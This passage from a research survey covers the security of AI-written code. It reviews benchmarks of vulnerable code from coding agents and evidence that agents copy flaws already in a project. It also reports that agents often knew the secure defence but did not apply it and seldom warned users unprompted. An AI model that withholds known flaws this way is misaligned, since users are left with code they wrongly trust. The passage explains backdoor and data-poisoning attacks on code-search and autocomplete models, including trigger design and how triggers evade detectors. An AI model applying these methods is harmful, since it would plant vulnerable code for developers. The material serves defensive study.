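| Working programs with a flaw | 65/100 | 65% vulnerable |
| Vulnerable share of working programs | 65/90 | 72% vulnerable |

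All six headlines describe the same 100 programs. The secure-and-working rate is best for comparing tools, because an agent can't raise it by writing code that does nothing. The last row is the relevant one for a developer who throws away broken code and keeps the rest. Zhao and colleagues also report their SusVibes results this way, finding that 79.3% of the working solutions were insecure.

### Why models write these flaws

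Veracode attributes much of the problem to training data, arguing that models repeat the patterns they have seen most often, such as queries built by joining strings. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues found more direct evidence when they examined 120 failed attempts, 20 from each model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Kabanov also found that models repeated flaws that had been publicly documented before the models were trained.

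Frequency can't be the whole explanation. If models simply wrote the most common pattern, they should do badly on SQL injection, but they usually avoid it on Veracode's simple tasks. Veracode also suggests that old Java code explains why Java has the lowest pass rate of its four languages, 29% in spring 2026. This is plausible, and the mix of flaws can't be responsible, because Veracode tests every language on the same mix. But Veracode hasn't tested this explanation, for instance by training a model on newer Java and comparing the results.

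Another explanation is that companies train models to produce code that passes tests, and secure and insecure versions usually pass the same ones. The evidence fits this explanation but is mostly indirect. Models have improved much faster at writing working code than at writing secure code, and agents mainly check whether their code works. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write a tool that imports settings from an uploaded file. It wrote 33 checks and fixed a problem with damaged files, but none of its checks tried a malicious file, and all four hidden attacks succeeded. Showing that the training rewards cause this would require training the same model with and without a reward for security, which none of these studies did.

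The best evidence concerns requirements that the request leaves out. Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with one sentence added to every task, asking for secure as well as working code. The secure-and-working rate rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four. The added sentence almost certainly caused the increase, since the models and tasks stayed the same. These three models could evidently write safer code than they did by default. Kabanov also found that models could often name the right defence when asked, and in several cases a model described it in its planning notes but still wrote the vulnerable version.

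Even with the reminder, the code for most tasks was still insecure. Tasks involving private information and request forgery remained among the least secure, which suggests that a general reminder isn't enough for a model to work out which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse. Flawed code already in a project may also lead an agent to write insecure code. Wu and colleagues think this could be why filling a gap in old code was no safer than writing a large part from scratch.

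### What reduces the flaws, and what it costs

The added sentence is the cheapest remedy, and it did little harm to working code.

| Model | Secure and working, before | After | Working, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 89.3% | 91.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 73.6% | 70.4% |

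Kabanov found a much smaller gain from a reminder, 1 to 8 points on the SusVibes tasks. The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, so it isn't clear which of these explain the difference. The model clearly matters, because the same sentence nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's score but hardly changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. A team that wants to rely on a reminder should test it on the model it uses.

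More structured steps helped more in Kabanov's study. When a model first had to write a threat model (a description of who might attack the program and how), the share of code that was both secure and working rose to 43–49%. A separate security review of the finished code brought it to 47–56%. The extra steps multiplied computing costs by four or five. For a login page or payment system, this seems cheap compared with a break-in, but few people would pay it for every small edit.

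Having a model reason more is a less dependable remedy. Veracode reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning passed 70% to 72% of its tasks, well above the average of 55%, but this comparison is between different models. When Kabanov increased the reasoning while keeping the models the same, security didn't improve and the number of working solutions halved. Wu and colleagues ran every model at its highest reasoning setting and found that the models that took more steps weren't safer.

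A second model might securely solve some tasks that the first does not. The best single model solved 113 of the 450 tasks securely, while 198 (44%) were solved securely by at least one of the six models. Choosing among the six answers could not do better than 198, since that figure assumes someone always picks a secure one.

Companies can also train for security directly. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced an early method called SVEN, which uses about 1,600 programs from before and after security repairs to train a short string of numbers. Placed ahead of the request, these numbers steer the model without changing the model itself. SVEN raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3% for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

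He and Vechev found almost no loss of working code, but they measured it on a separate set of ordinary programming problems. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) later tested security and function on the same tasks and found that this kind of training made code safer partly by making it less likely to work. SVEN's 92.3% comes from a scanner checking for flaws that the training covered, so it isn't comparable with the 25.1% from Wu and colleagues.

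With scanner feedback, a static scanner checks code the model has already written, and the model uses the warnings to try again. The tool that Sajadi and colleagues built for Stack Overflow questions works in much the same way. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2025) reports that Copilot's chat assistant fixed up to 55.5% of the flaws when given scanner warnings. According to Vonk, Veracode concluded in an October post that a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without one.

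That may be true, but Veracode's tests also use its own scanner for grading. If the same scanner flags the flaws and then grades the corrected code, the score will rise even if the model has only rewritten the code so that the rule no longer matches. A fair test would use a scanner for feedback and real attacks for grading, along with functional tests to catch repairs that break the program. False alarms are also a problem, because each one takes up a developer's time or prompts an agent to change code that was fine.

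Scanners have an advantage with log injection and cross-site scripting, the two flaws that models handle worst on Veracode's test. Finding either flaw requires tracing input through the program to where it ends up, which scanners are designed to do. They are much less likely to help with the LocalAI task, because a general-purpose scanner can't determine which folder the server is allowed to read until someone on the project decides that and writes it down.

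## Coding agents that copy flaws already in a project

Wu and colleagues suspected that flawed code already in a project leads agents to write more of it. If so, one developer's old mistake could spread without anyone planting an example.

### Early signs in completion tools

Pearce and colleagues came across this effect in 2021 while testing 17 variations of a single database query. With the original file, six of Copilot's 25 programs were open to SQL injection. When the researchers added a safely written database function above the gap Copilot had to fill, none of its 18 programs had the flaw. When they made the added function vulnerable, 17 of 18 did. No other change, such as rewording a comment or switching database libraries, had nearly as much effect. The test covered only one query and one early tool, but the comparison leaves little doubt that the added function caused the difference.

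Newer editors take in much more of the project. Some track what the developer has recently viewed and changed, propose the next edit, and apply it when the developer presses Tab. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested these next-edit suggestions when the edit history contained queries built unsafely by joining strings, but the code at the cursor used safe parameters. Zeta, the open model behind the Zed editor, suggested the unsafe form in 33% of trials, and four editors did so in 55% on average. In every trial, Zeta also suggested a password or key that the user had typed and then deleted. The editors did so in 90% of trials.

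Each editor had only ten trials per situation, and results for the edit history ranged from 0% in Zed to 80% in Cursor. No matched run used a clean history, so some of these suggestions might have been unsafe anyway.

Defective code can influence AI coding tools even after a developer has disabled it by turning it into a comment. *Comment Traps* (2025) reports that such code led Copilot and Cursor to write more defective code, up to 58.17%. Telling the tools to ignore it reduced defects by at most 21.84%.

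### One task in two versions of a project

An agent decides which files to read, so it might find better or worse examples than a completion tool. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich tested whether the security of existing code affects the code agents write. They gave agents the same task, prompt and tests in two versions of a project. The versions differed only in whether related code (code that does a similar job) was secure, so any difference in the new code beyond chance must come from the related code.

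They scored each version by its secure-and-working rate, the share of attempts that worked and passed every security test for the task. The gap is the rate in the secure version minus the rate in the insecure one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 91% in the secure versions of some C and C++ projects and 42% in the insecure versions, a gap of 49 percentage points (the paper prints its gaps with a percent sign). The model's rate was therefore less than half as high in the insecure versions.

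One task came from OpenSC, a program for using smart cards. The agent had to fill a gap in code that builds a file's path by adding two bytes to a list of fixed size. If the list is already full, the bytes land outside it and corrupt other data. A neighbouring file does the same job for another type of card. Simplified, it reads:

```
# Only in the secure version of the neighbouring file
if path.length >= MAX_LENGTH - 2: return error

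# In both versions
append two bytes to path
```

GPT-5.6 Sol found the neighbouring file in both versions of the project and copied its logic. In the secure version, it wrote that it was applying the block "verbatim", and it copied the check too. The insecure version had no check to copy, and the researchers' test input crashed the program.

### Web applications with unrelated neighbours

In the first of the study's two settings, where they had more control, Sun and colleagues took 24 small web applications, such as an auction tracker and a template manager. They asked for each application in four frameworks, one each for Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust, which made 96 tasks. The security tests attacked the finished application and covered seven kinds of flaw, including SQL injection, command injection and poorly protected passwords.

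Up to five finished applications were in neighbouring folders. The new application didn't need them, and the prompt didn't mention them. The researchers wrote a secure and an insecure version of each one and checked that both worked. They also ran every task without neighbouring applications, as a baseline. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with a few entries calculated from the published averages.

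| Model | With insecure neighbours | With secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The average loss of 3.4 points is small. Each model made 288 attempts per condition, so the losses amount to between 6 and 13 attempts, and chance could explain a difference of that size in any one model. The overall pattern is more convincing because all three models did worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones. When the prompt told agents to follow the existing style, both effects grew as the number of neighbours rose from one to five.

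Agents seem to copy particular insecure patterns rather than the general level of care in the surrounding code. Sun and colleagues checked this by using neighbours with kinds of flaws that the new application's tests didn't cover. The test results changed only slightly, and in both directions. When the researchers introduced one kind of flaw at a time, the same kind increased most in the new code for poorly protected passwords, cross-site scripting, and path traversal, in which an outsider chooses which file the program opens.

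### Real C and C++ projects

The second setting used 20 places with known memory-safety flaws in five real projects, including the video tool FFmpeg and the document tool Ghostscript. The researchers removed the code at each place and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention the flaw. They did this in both the original project and a version where they had rewritten similar code by hand, making it secure if most of it had been insecure, and insecure if most had been secure.

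All five agents did worse in the insecure versions, by an average of 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 49 points, and the smallest was 25. The five included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were newer than the models in the web tests.

Some of the gap between 3.4 and 35.4 arises because the two figures use different comparisons. The first compares insecure neighbours with no neighbours, while the second compares insecure code with secure code. Comparing insecure with secure code on the web tasks gives 7.8. The C and C++ tasks can't have a neutral baseline because the agent has to use the surrounding project.

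Even so, a gap of 35.4 points is more than four times one of 7.8. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to read existing code to fill in missing code in a C project, whereas it can write a web application without opening the neighbouring folders. That is probably a large part of the reason. The selection of tasks must matter too, since every C and C++ task had closely similar code elsewhere in the project, and a single missing check could decide the result, as in OpenSC. A web application has to pass tests for several flaws at once, so copying one flaw from a neighbour doesn't lower its score if it would have failed another test anyway. The study didn't separate these explanations, but the choice of models can't account for the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol had a gap of 12.5 points in one setting and 49 in the other.

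The 35.4 is therefore an estimate for places where a close match exists. The researchers started from 1,507 known flaws, 804 of which had a repair within a single function. Automatic matching found similar code elsewhere for 253 of those. The researchers reviewed about 50 by hand and kept 20, 16 of them from three projects. With so few projects, the average could change considerably in a larger sample, but a drop of at least 25 points in every model is unlikely to be due to chance.

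The tests were also narrow. They counted an attempt as working if the project built, and as secure if one input known to trigger the original flaw no longer did, so code that did the wrong job or had a different flaw could pass both. This affects the absolute scores more than the gap between the two versions, since both faced the same tests. Some models may also have seen the original projects in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source code in half of its attempts but had no internet access, and familiarity with the projects evidently didn't protect it from copying flaws.

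### How much one bad example matters

Most projects contain both good and bad code. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how a single bad example affects the code a model writes. They built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. In 74 of these tasks, the project contained similar code with the same weakness. When they added one such example to the model's context, the share of code that worked but was exploitable rose by 6.3 percentage points, even though the context also included the correct safeguard. The same amount of irrelevant code raised it by 0.6 points.

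In Yu and colleagues' tests of Claude Code and SWE-agent, the agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of runs. When the project contained an insecure example, they saw that example in 43–51% of runs. Only 9% of their searches named a security concept.

Searching by similarity makes this worse. In OpenEMR, a program for medical records, the rule about who may amend a patient's record appeared in a file for a different page. The pages most like the one the model had to write had no permission check. Methods that looked for code useful to the task tended to find those pages, and none produced more than three secure results in 18 attempts. When the researchers supplied the file containing the rule, 12 of 18 were secure. The other six were insecure even though the model had the rule, and four of them checked the permission only after the program had processed the request.

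### What instructions change

Sun and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the prompt. Each range in the table covers all five agents on the C and C++ tasks.

| Added instruction | Gap between secure and insecure versions |
|---|---|
| None | 25–49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39–55 points |
| Beware of bugs in existing code, or follow security best practices | 11–32 points |

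In the web tasks, asking an agent to follow the existing style increased the benefit of secure neighbouring code, but it also doubled GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code, to 9 points.

In the web tasks, the warning about existing bugs brought Claude Opus 5 back to its baseline, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and did nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with no instruction. Agents also benefited less from secure neighbouring code when given the warning than when told to follow the style. They seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without getting much better at telling which parts were unsafe.

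The general security reminder raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was secure from 42% to 68% in the insecure C and C++ versions and to 100% in the secure ones. Because both rates rose, the remaining 32-point gap understates how much the reminder helped.

Two other studies found much less benefit. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a reminder raised security by 1.3 points but reduced working code by 1.8 points. Zhao and colleagues gave agents hints about the kind of flaw to avoid, which raised security by about 3 points but reduced working code by up to 7 points. Wu and colleagues found gains of 15 to 21 points for three models, closer to the ETH Zurich result. The Wu and ETH Zurich studies used newer models, which may respond better to such reminders, but the tasks also differed.

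### Recognising the flaw afterwards

An agent might copy a flaw because it doesn't recognize it as one. To test this, Sun and colleagues returned to the vulnerable code that three agents had written in the insecure C and C++ versions, using at most 60 pieces per agent. They continued each conversation in two branches, asking the agent in one to review its code for bugs and in the other to explain why it had written the code that way. They also checked whether the agent's original closing message had warned about the flaw.

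| Model | Named the flaw in review | Explained its choice by similar vulnerable code | Warned without being asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% | 3.9% |

A review counted only if it named the specific flaw. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a similar result from a different test, in which models flagged 70 of 89 programs they had written (78.7%) as vulnerable. As in Kabanov's tests, the models usually had the knowledge they needed but hadn't applied it.

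The explanations are weaker evidence on their own because they may not describe what actually led the model to produce the code. Here they are consistent with the controlled comparison, which had already shown that related code changes the result.

A separate review step therefore looks worthwhile. If a review caught 69.9% of these flaws and every repair succeeded, about 30 of every 100 would remain. The review should also cost much less than having a person look for the same flaws. But both studies asked models only about code known to be vulnerable, so neither shows how often the same reviewer would raise a false alarm about sound code.

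*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a better test, which pairs each vulnerable change with a version in which the flaw is repaired. The agent reviews the two versions as separate tasks. It gets credit for detecting a flaw only if the flaw is present and the agent explains its cause.

It also isn't clear who should do the review. The ETH Zurich agents reviewed their own work in the same conversation. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for review by an independent agent, with people involved when that agent is uncertain or the change is especially risky. An independent agent would not be biased by having written the code, but it would read the same project and might treat the existing flawed code as evidence that the pattern is acceptable. It may also miss the same flaws if it runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code.

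In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude rebuild ten standard Linux programs, using fresh agents for separate stages of the work, including a final audit. They then fed random input to the new and original versions. The new versions were typically as reliable as the originals, and often more so. This is encouraging for a disciplined workflow as a whole, but it is weak evidence on whether an audit catches copied flaws, because the agents worked from the manuals and weren't allowed to consult the original source code.

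If reviewers correct only the new code, the next agent can still copy the old flaw. Sun and colleagues warn that flaws could multiply this way over many contributions, though they tested only a single step. They advise developers to repair existing flaws before giving an agent new tasks. The agents' explanations could help developers find these flaws, since about three-quarters mentioned similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project.

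## A backdoor that lifts vulnerable code in search results

An attacker who can change a search engine's ranking can deliberately spread a flaw by putting one vulnerable snippet in front of many developers, whereas an agent that copies a flaw from a neighbouring file does so by accident. Since 2022, several research groups have built backdoors that raise marked snippets in the results whenever a query contains a chosen word. These backdoors work in the laboratory, but less well than the headline figures suggest.

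### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs to influence some of the comment and code pairs used to train the search model. In these pairs, the attacker adds a marker (the trigger) to code whose comment contains a chosen word, such as "file". This code doesn't have to be vulnerable. With enough of these pairs, the model learns to associate the marker with the word, much as it learns to associate calls to `open` with "file".

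The attacker also needs a vulnerable snippet with the same marker in the collection that developers search. When a question contains "file", the poisoned model scores this snippet too highly. Other questions get normal results. The marker shouldn't raise the snippet's score in a model that hasn't been poisoned.

### Inserted logging code

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *You See What I Want You to See*, were the first to try a backdoor attack on code search. Their marker was a few lines of Python that import a logging tool and add a loop that never runs, so the program behaves as before. They put it in every training snippet whose comment contained "file", about 6% of the Python training data from CodeSearchNet.

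For each test question containing "file", they took a snippet from halfway down the clean model's list, marked it, and recorded where the poisoned model placed it. The average normalised rank (ANR) expresses this as a share of the list:

ANR = (1/|Q|) × Σ rank(qᵢ, s′) / |S|,

where Q is the set of test questions, s′ is the marked snippet and |S| is the number of snippets in the list. A lower figure is better for the attacker. Success at k is the share of questions for which the marked snippet reaches the top k places:

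ASR@k = (number of questions with rank(qᵢ, s′) ≤ k) / |Q|.

If the list has 1,000 snippets and the marked snippet ranks 4th, 60th and 270th for three questions, the average normalised rank is (0.004 + 0.060 + 0.270) / 3, or 11.1%, and success at 5 is one in three. Ranks of 110, 111 and 113 would give the same average, but success at 5 would be zero.

The researchers checked that the engine still worked by measuring its mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. An engine scores 1 if it always ranks the correct answer first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second.

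| Search model | Average rank, clean | Average rank, poisoned | Top five, poisoned | MRR, clean | MRR, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 50.37% | 4.43% | 72.96% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Transformer | 48.86% | 7.91% | 5.21% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| CodeBERT | 43.81% | 29.07% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The attack worked best on BiRNN, the worst of the search engines. BiRNN is an older type of network that often failed to put the right answer anywhere near the top, so few people would choose it over CodeBERT. No marked snippet reached CodeBERT's top five. CodeBERT had already trained on a large amount of code before learning to search, and Wan and colleagues think this made it more resistant.

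In one example, a developer asks the Transformer model for code to remove a file and ignore the error if it doesn't exist. The clean model ranked a vulnerable answer ninth, and the poisoned model ranked the marked version first. The code deletes the file by passing the file's name to the operating system's command line, which makes command injection possible.

### A few letters in a name

Logging code that never runs looks odd to anyone who reads it. In 2023, Sun and colleagues at Nanjing and Purdue universities introduced BADCODE, which instead adds only a short token to the name of a function or variable. For example, `add` might become `add_num`, which looks like an ordinary name.

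Their main example is the query "return whether the given URI is valid". A URI is an identifier such as a web address. One snippet that answers the query, from OAuthLib, a Python library that helps websites handle logins, uses a faulty pattern to recognise one kind of address. An attacker can send an address that takes so long to check against the pattern that the website stops responding. The clean model ranked this snippet 13th. The snippet ranked first after the researchers trained the model to link "URI" with the token `sh` and added `sh` to a name in the snippet.

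How far marked snippets rise depends heavily on the token. Sun and colleagues first tried arbitrary tokens with the search word "file", which moved marked snippets only from the middle of the list to an average of 44.87% of the way down. One token, `attack`, lowered them to 61.67%. Common tokens such as `name` and `get` did no better, because they appear in code for all kinds of questions. Tokens that are common in code about files but rare in code for other frequent search words raised the snippets to 21.27%.

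The training method explains the difference. A search model learns to match comments with code mostly from real overlaps in meaning, so training teaches it little about an arbitrary token. In Python, however, `rb` and `wb` are the settings for reading and writing a file as raw bytes, so a model trained on clean code already connects them with "file". The poisoned pairs strengthen this existing link. A token like `get` also appears with "file", but it appears with hundreds of other words too, and training on those pairs works against the link.

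The main experiment covered three search words ("file", "data" and "return") and two models, CodeBERT and CodeT5.

| Marker | Average normalised rank | Top five | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 47.36% | – | 0.928 |
| Logging code, always the same | 27.72% | 0.03% | 0.924 |
| Logging code, varied | 31.42% | 0% | 0.925 |
| BADCODE, one token | 11.13% | 1.58% | 0.923 |
| BADCODE, varied tokens | 23.24% | 0% | 0.918 |

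Search quality hardly changed, so an operator who tested the poisoned engine on ordinary questions would see nothing wrong. The 11.13% figure makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it typically was, because for CodeBERT it uses the most successful of five tokens tried for each word. The average across all 15 tokens was 17.94%, with 0.39% of snippets in the top five. Using the best token is defensible, since an attacker could also try several on a trial model and keep the best, but a first guess would usually do worse. The attack was weaker in Java, at 23.21%.

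### From place 111 to the first page

Sun and colleagues summarise their result as getting vulnerable code into the top 11% of search results by changing one name. A rank of 11.13% is about place 111 in a list of 1,000 snippets, too low to appear on a first page of ten results. In CodeSearchNet's full Python collection of 457,461 snippets, it would be around place 50,900. Their summary also leaves out the poisoned training data, without which changing the name would have little effect.

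Testing the attack on a snippet that starts halfway down the list is strange, because a snippet there is more or less a random piece of code. It might convert dates when the developer asked how to delete a file, and the developer would probably skip it even if it ranked first. An attacker can instead write vulnerable code that does what the question asks. The OAuthLib snippet started in 13th place because it does check URIs.

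Sun and colleagues therefore also marked snippets that started in place 11, just below the first page. Of these, 78.75% reached the top ten and 40.06% reached the top five. With logging code, 64.90% reached the top ten and 20.75% reached the top five.

This starting point is more realistic, and it makes the attack look far more dangerous than the 1.58% does. But a snippet in place 11 needs to rise only one place to count as a success at 10. Almost any change to a name shifts the score a little, so some snippets would rise that far in a clean model too, and the researchers give no such comparison. The 40.06% is better evidence because it requires a rise of at least six places and is about twice the older attack's rate.

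So the backdoor seems to modestly raise the rank of code that was already close to the top. Most of the attacker's success comes from writing a snippet that matches the question well, which requires no poisoning. In the invented bank example, the vulnerable query ranked first even in a clean search engine. A backdoor becomes useful when many good answers compete for the first page, but nobody has shown how well it works in that case. A snippet ranked 11th in a random sample of 1,000 would rank roughly 11,000th in a collection of a million.

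### How much poison it takes

Sun and colleagues put the poisoned share at 5% to 12% of the training data, depending on the search word. It includes every training snippet whose comment contains that word, roughly 21,000 to 49,000 in all. An outsider can't edit other people's code, so the attacker would have to publish a similar amount of poisoned code and hope that the company collects it.

The attack weakened quickly when the researchers poisoned less of the data. For "file", marking a quarter of the relevant snippets (about 6,600, or 1.6% of the training data) raised marked code only to 31.61% in the search ranking, compared with 10.42% when they marked all of them. Souly and colleagues made language models write gibberish with 250 documents, far fewer than the 6,600 snippets used here.

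These amounts may not be the minimum. Some of the same researchers later reported average ranks of about 9% to 11% for BADCODE with 2% of the data poisoned. The two experiments used different setups, so it isn't clear why the later one needed so much less. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, found that choosing which samples to poison makes backdoors in code models more successful at very low poisoning rates. Their method's advantage over other ways of choosing samples grew as the rate fell.

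An attacker who trains the model can do much better. *BadCS* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) changed the training so that the model gave extra weight to the poisoned examples. Marked snippets initially ranked 500th reached the top five for 81% to 100% of questions, even in CodeBERT and a related model. Search quality stayed the same or improved slightly, which would help the attacker persuade people to use the model.

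This is a different threat from BADCODE because somebody has to accept a finished model from the attacker. But one of the BadCS experiments suggests that poisoned data alone can be powerful against weaker models. When Qi and colleagues used normal training and only chose the poisoned pairs more carefully, 93% to 100% of marked snippets reached the top five results in BiRNN and Transformer. They paired questions with unrelated code, so the marker was one of the few things linking the two. A company that filters out badly matched pairs might therefore remove many of the poisoned ones. They didn't report this comparison for CodeBERT.

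Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, studied an attacker who publishes a tampered search model on a site such as Hugging Face, where developers download ready-made models. The researchers also planted vulnerable snippets amounting to 0.05% of the searchable collection. The model ranked a planted snippet in the top five in 51.29% of targeted cases when the attacker knew the collection's contents, and about as often when the attacker didn't. In the same tests, BADCODE got a planted snippet into the top five in only about 1% of cases, which fits its original results.

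### Whether anyone would notice the marker

Sun and colleagues tested whether people could spot the markers. They split six computer science undergraduates into two groups of three. One group learned about backdoors in image recognition, and the other about backdoors in text. Each group then looked for marked code among 100 snippets, 25 of which were marked, and decided by majority vote.

The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged snippets that really were marked) and recall R (the share of marked snippets that the group found):

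F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The groups scored 0.87 and 0.98 on the varied logging code and 0.35 to 0.46 on BADCODE. Flagging all 100 snippets would score 0.40. In the best BADCODE result, the group found 10 of the 25 marked snippets and wrongly flagged about eight clean ones, so the students did better than chance, but not well enough to be useful.

This study is decent evidence that a token in a name is harder to see than a block of pointless code, but weak evidence about how developers would behave. It tested only six students, who were looking for markers in otherwise clean snippets. A working developer wouldn't be looking for markers but might notice the vulnerability itself, which the study didn't test.

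Two standard detectors did no better than the students. Both use the trained model's internal representation of each snippet. Activation clustering sorts the snippets into two groups, on the assumption that the poisoned ones will end up together, and spectral signatures flags the most unusual snippets. On BADCODE, activation clustering caught 4% to 17% of poisoned snippets, and spectral signatures caught 5% to 8%. In 15 of the 16 tests, the detector flagged clean snippets at a higher rate than poisoned ones, so deleting the same number of snippets at random would have worked slightly better.

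Other detectors have had more success with marked names. Qi and colleagues tried one that hides each token in turn and checks how much the model's representation changes. It caught 71% to 100% of the BadCS examples with a changed function name. But in the two models pre-trained on code, it caught none of the examples with inserted logging code, the marker that people found easiest to see.

### Cleaning the data and repairing the model

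KillBadCode has the best results against BADCODE. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, a paper that shares some authors with BADCODE. Most code is repetitive and easy to predict, so they trained a simple statistical model on a small amount of clean code to measure how surprising a snippet is. A marker makes code more surprising, so removing it should make the code look more natural.

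Many harmless names have the same effect in a single snippet, so KillBadCode adds up the effect of removing each token across the whole dataset. An attacker has to repeat a marker many times for the model to learn it, while an unusual but harmless name appears in few places. The method then deletes every snippet that contains a suspicious token. Across 20 tests covering code search and three other tasks, it caught 100% of poisoned snippets on average and wrongly deleted 8.30% of clean ones. That loss seems acceptable for a company with plenty of training data. The fastest run took five minutes.

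KillBadCode helps only people who can filter the data before training. Someone who downloads a finished model needs a way to repair it. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes EliBadCode, which searches for a combination of name fragments that triggers the backdoor, then trains the model to stop responding to that combination. The defender needs full access to the model and clean examples.

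EliBadCode moved BADCODE's marked snippets from about 9–11% of the way down the search results to 25–26%, with almost no loss of search quality. Extra training on clean data moved them only to 15–16%. A clean model places such snippets near the middle, so EliBadCode undid less than half of the lift. The effect on a snippet that starts near the first page is unclear, because the researchers measured only the distance from the middle.

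The repaired models are about as easy to manipulate as some unattacked models. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for tokens that raise a snippet's rank in models trained on clean data. The tokens they found lifted snippets from the middle of the list to an average of 24–32% of the way down. For the query "Read credentials from file", renaming a variable from `path` to `filename` moved a snippet with a hard-coded secret key from sixth place to second.

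This works for the same reason as BADCODE's choice of tokens. Code about files often contains the word `filename`, so the model associates the word with a good match. An attacker could therefore move code up some places in the results by choosing names well. The effect is weaker than a backdoor's, but it requires no influence over training. Finding the best tokens does require access to the model or a similar one.

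Newer attacks also evade some defences. Li and colleagues confirmed that KillBadCode caught all the poisoned examples from effective earlier attacks such as BADCODE, but it did poorly against their own attack. They had chosen markers common in vulnerable code, so the marked snippets looked natural.

*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses coding style as the marker, for example a `while` loop where most programmers would write a `for` loop. A defender can disable markers in names by consistently renaming everything in the dataset, but this doesn't change the loops. When Ye and colleagues had a language model rewrite the code in a standard style, the rewriting disrupted over 97% of the older markers but only about 63% of theirs. Renaming would probably also make code search less accurate, because the model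 relies heavily on names to identify what a snippet does.

### Research models and current tools

None of these studies showed that an attacker had affected a deployed search engine. In the experiments on BADCODE, BadCS and logging code, the researchers trained their own models on CodeSearchNet and added the poisoned data themselves. They showed that such models can learn a backdoor, but not that an outsider could get enough poisoned data past a company's data selection.

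Current coding tools still compare embeddings, so the basic weakness could carry over. Better search quality doesn't guarantee protection. Wan and colleagues found that the best of their three models was the most resistant. But BADCODE worked better on CodeT5 than on CodeBERT, even though CodeT5 was slightly better at finding the right answer. GitHub's newer model for Copilot is trained on near misses, so it has to distinguish between snippets that differ only slightly. This might make it ignore a meaningless token or become more sensitive to one, and finding out would require poisoning a model trained this way.

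Getting a marked snippet into the searchable collection is probably a bigger obstacle for the attacker. Coding assistants often search the developer's own project, and Wan and colleagues excluded private company code from their attack because an outsider can't add a snippet to it. One could still get in through an accepted contribution or open-source code that a developer copies into the project. A search engine for public code is much more open to this part of the attack.

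People who build their own search tool from a downloaded model and fill it with public code are probably the most exposed. They take in both the attacker's training, through the model, and the attacker's snippets, through the public code, as in the study by Li and colleagues. Only the top few results have to be vulnerable, because an assistant uses little else. Downloading the model from a publisher they have reason to trust would remove much of this risk.

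The defences described here all look for the marker or the backdoor, but the harm comes from the vulnerable code. An operator could also run a static scanner over the collection and rank flagged snippets lower, much as Fischer and colleagues proposed for web search. A scanner would have a good chance of catching the snippet that passes a file name to the command line, whether it ranked first because of a backdoor, a well-chosen variable name or chance. It might well miss the faulty address pattern in OAuthLib unless it had a rule for patterns that take too long to check.

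## Poisoned training data in tools that write code

An attacker who targets a search engine has to get a vulnerable snippet into its collection, but a tool that writes code can reproduce an insecure choice in a new program if its model's training data contained enough examples of it. Researchers have shown this with small models since 2020, and the main dispute is over how many planted examples a large model would require.

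### Autocomplete in 2020

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues attacked two autocomplete models, one built on OpenAI's GPT-2 and the other on Pythia, a design Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. They trained their own copies on 2,800 popular Python projects from GitHub. Both models are long out of date, but later attacks work in much the same way.

The researchers picked three settings that a developer has to choose and made the model favour an unsafe option for each. The first was ECB mode for encryption. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for encrypted connections that lets an eavesdropper steal login details. Developers can easily accept SSLv3 by mistake, because the usual safe setting in Python had a similar name, SSLv23. The third was using too few rounds of hashing to turn a password into an encryption key.

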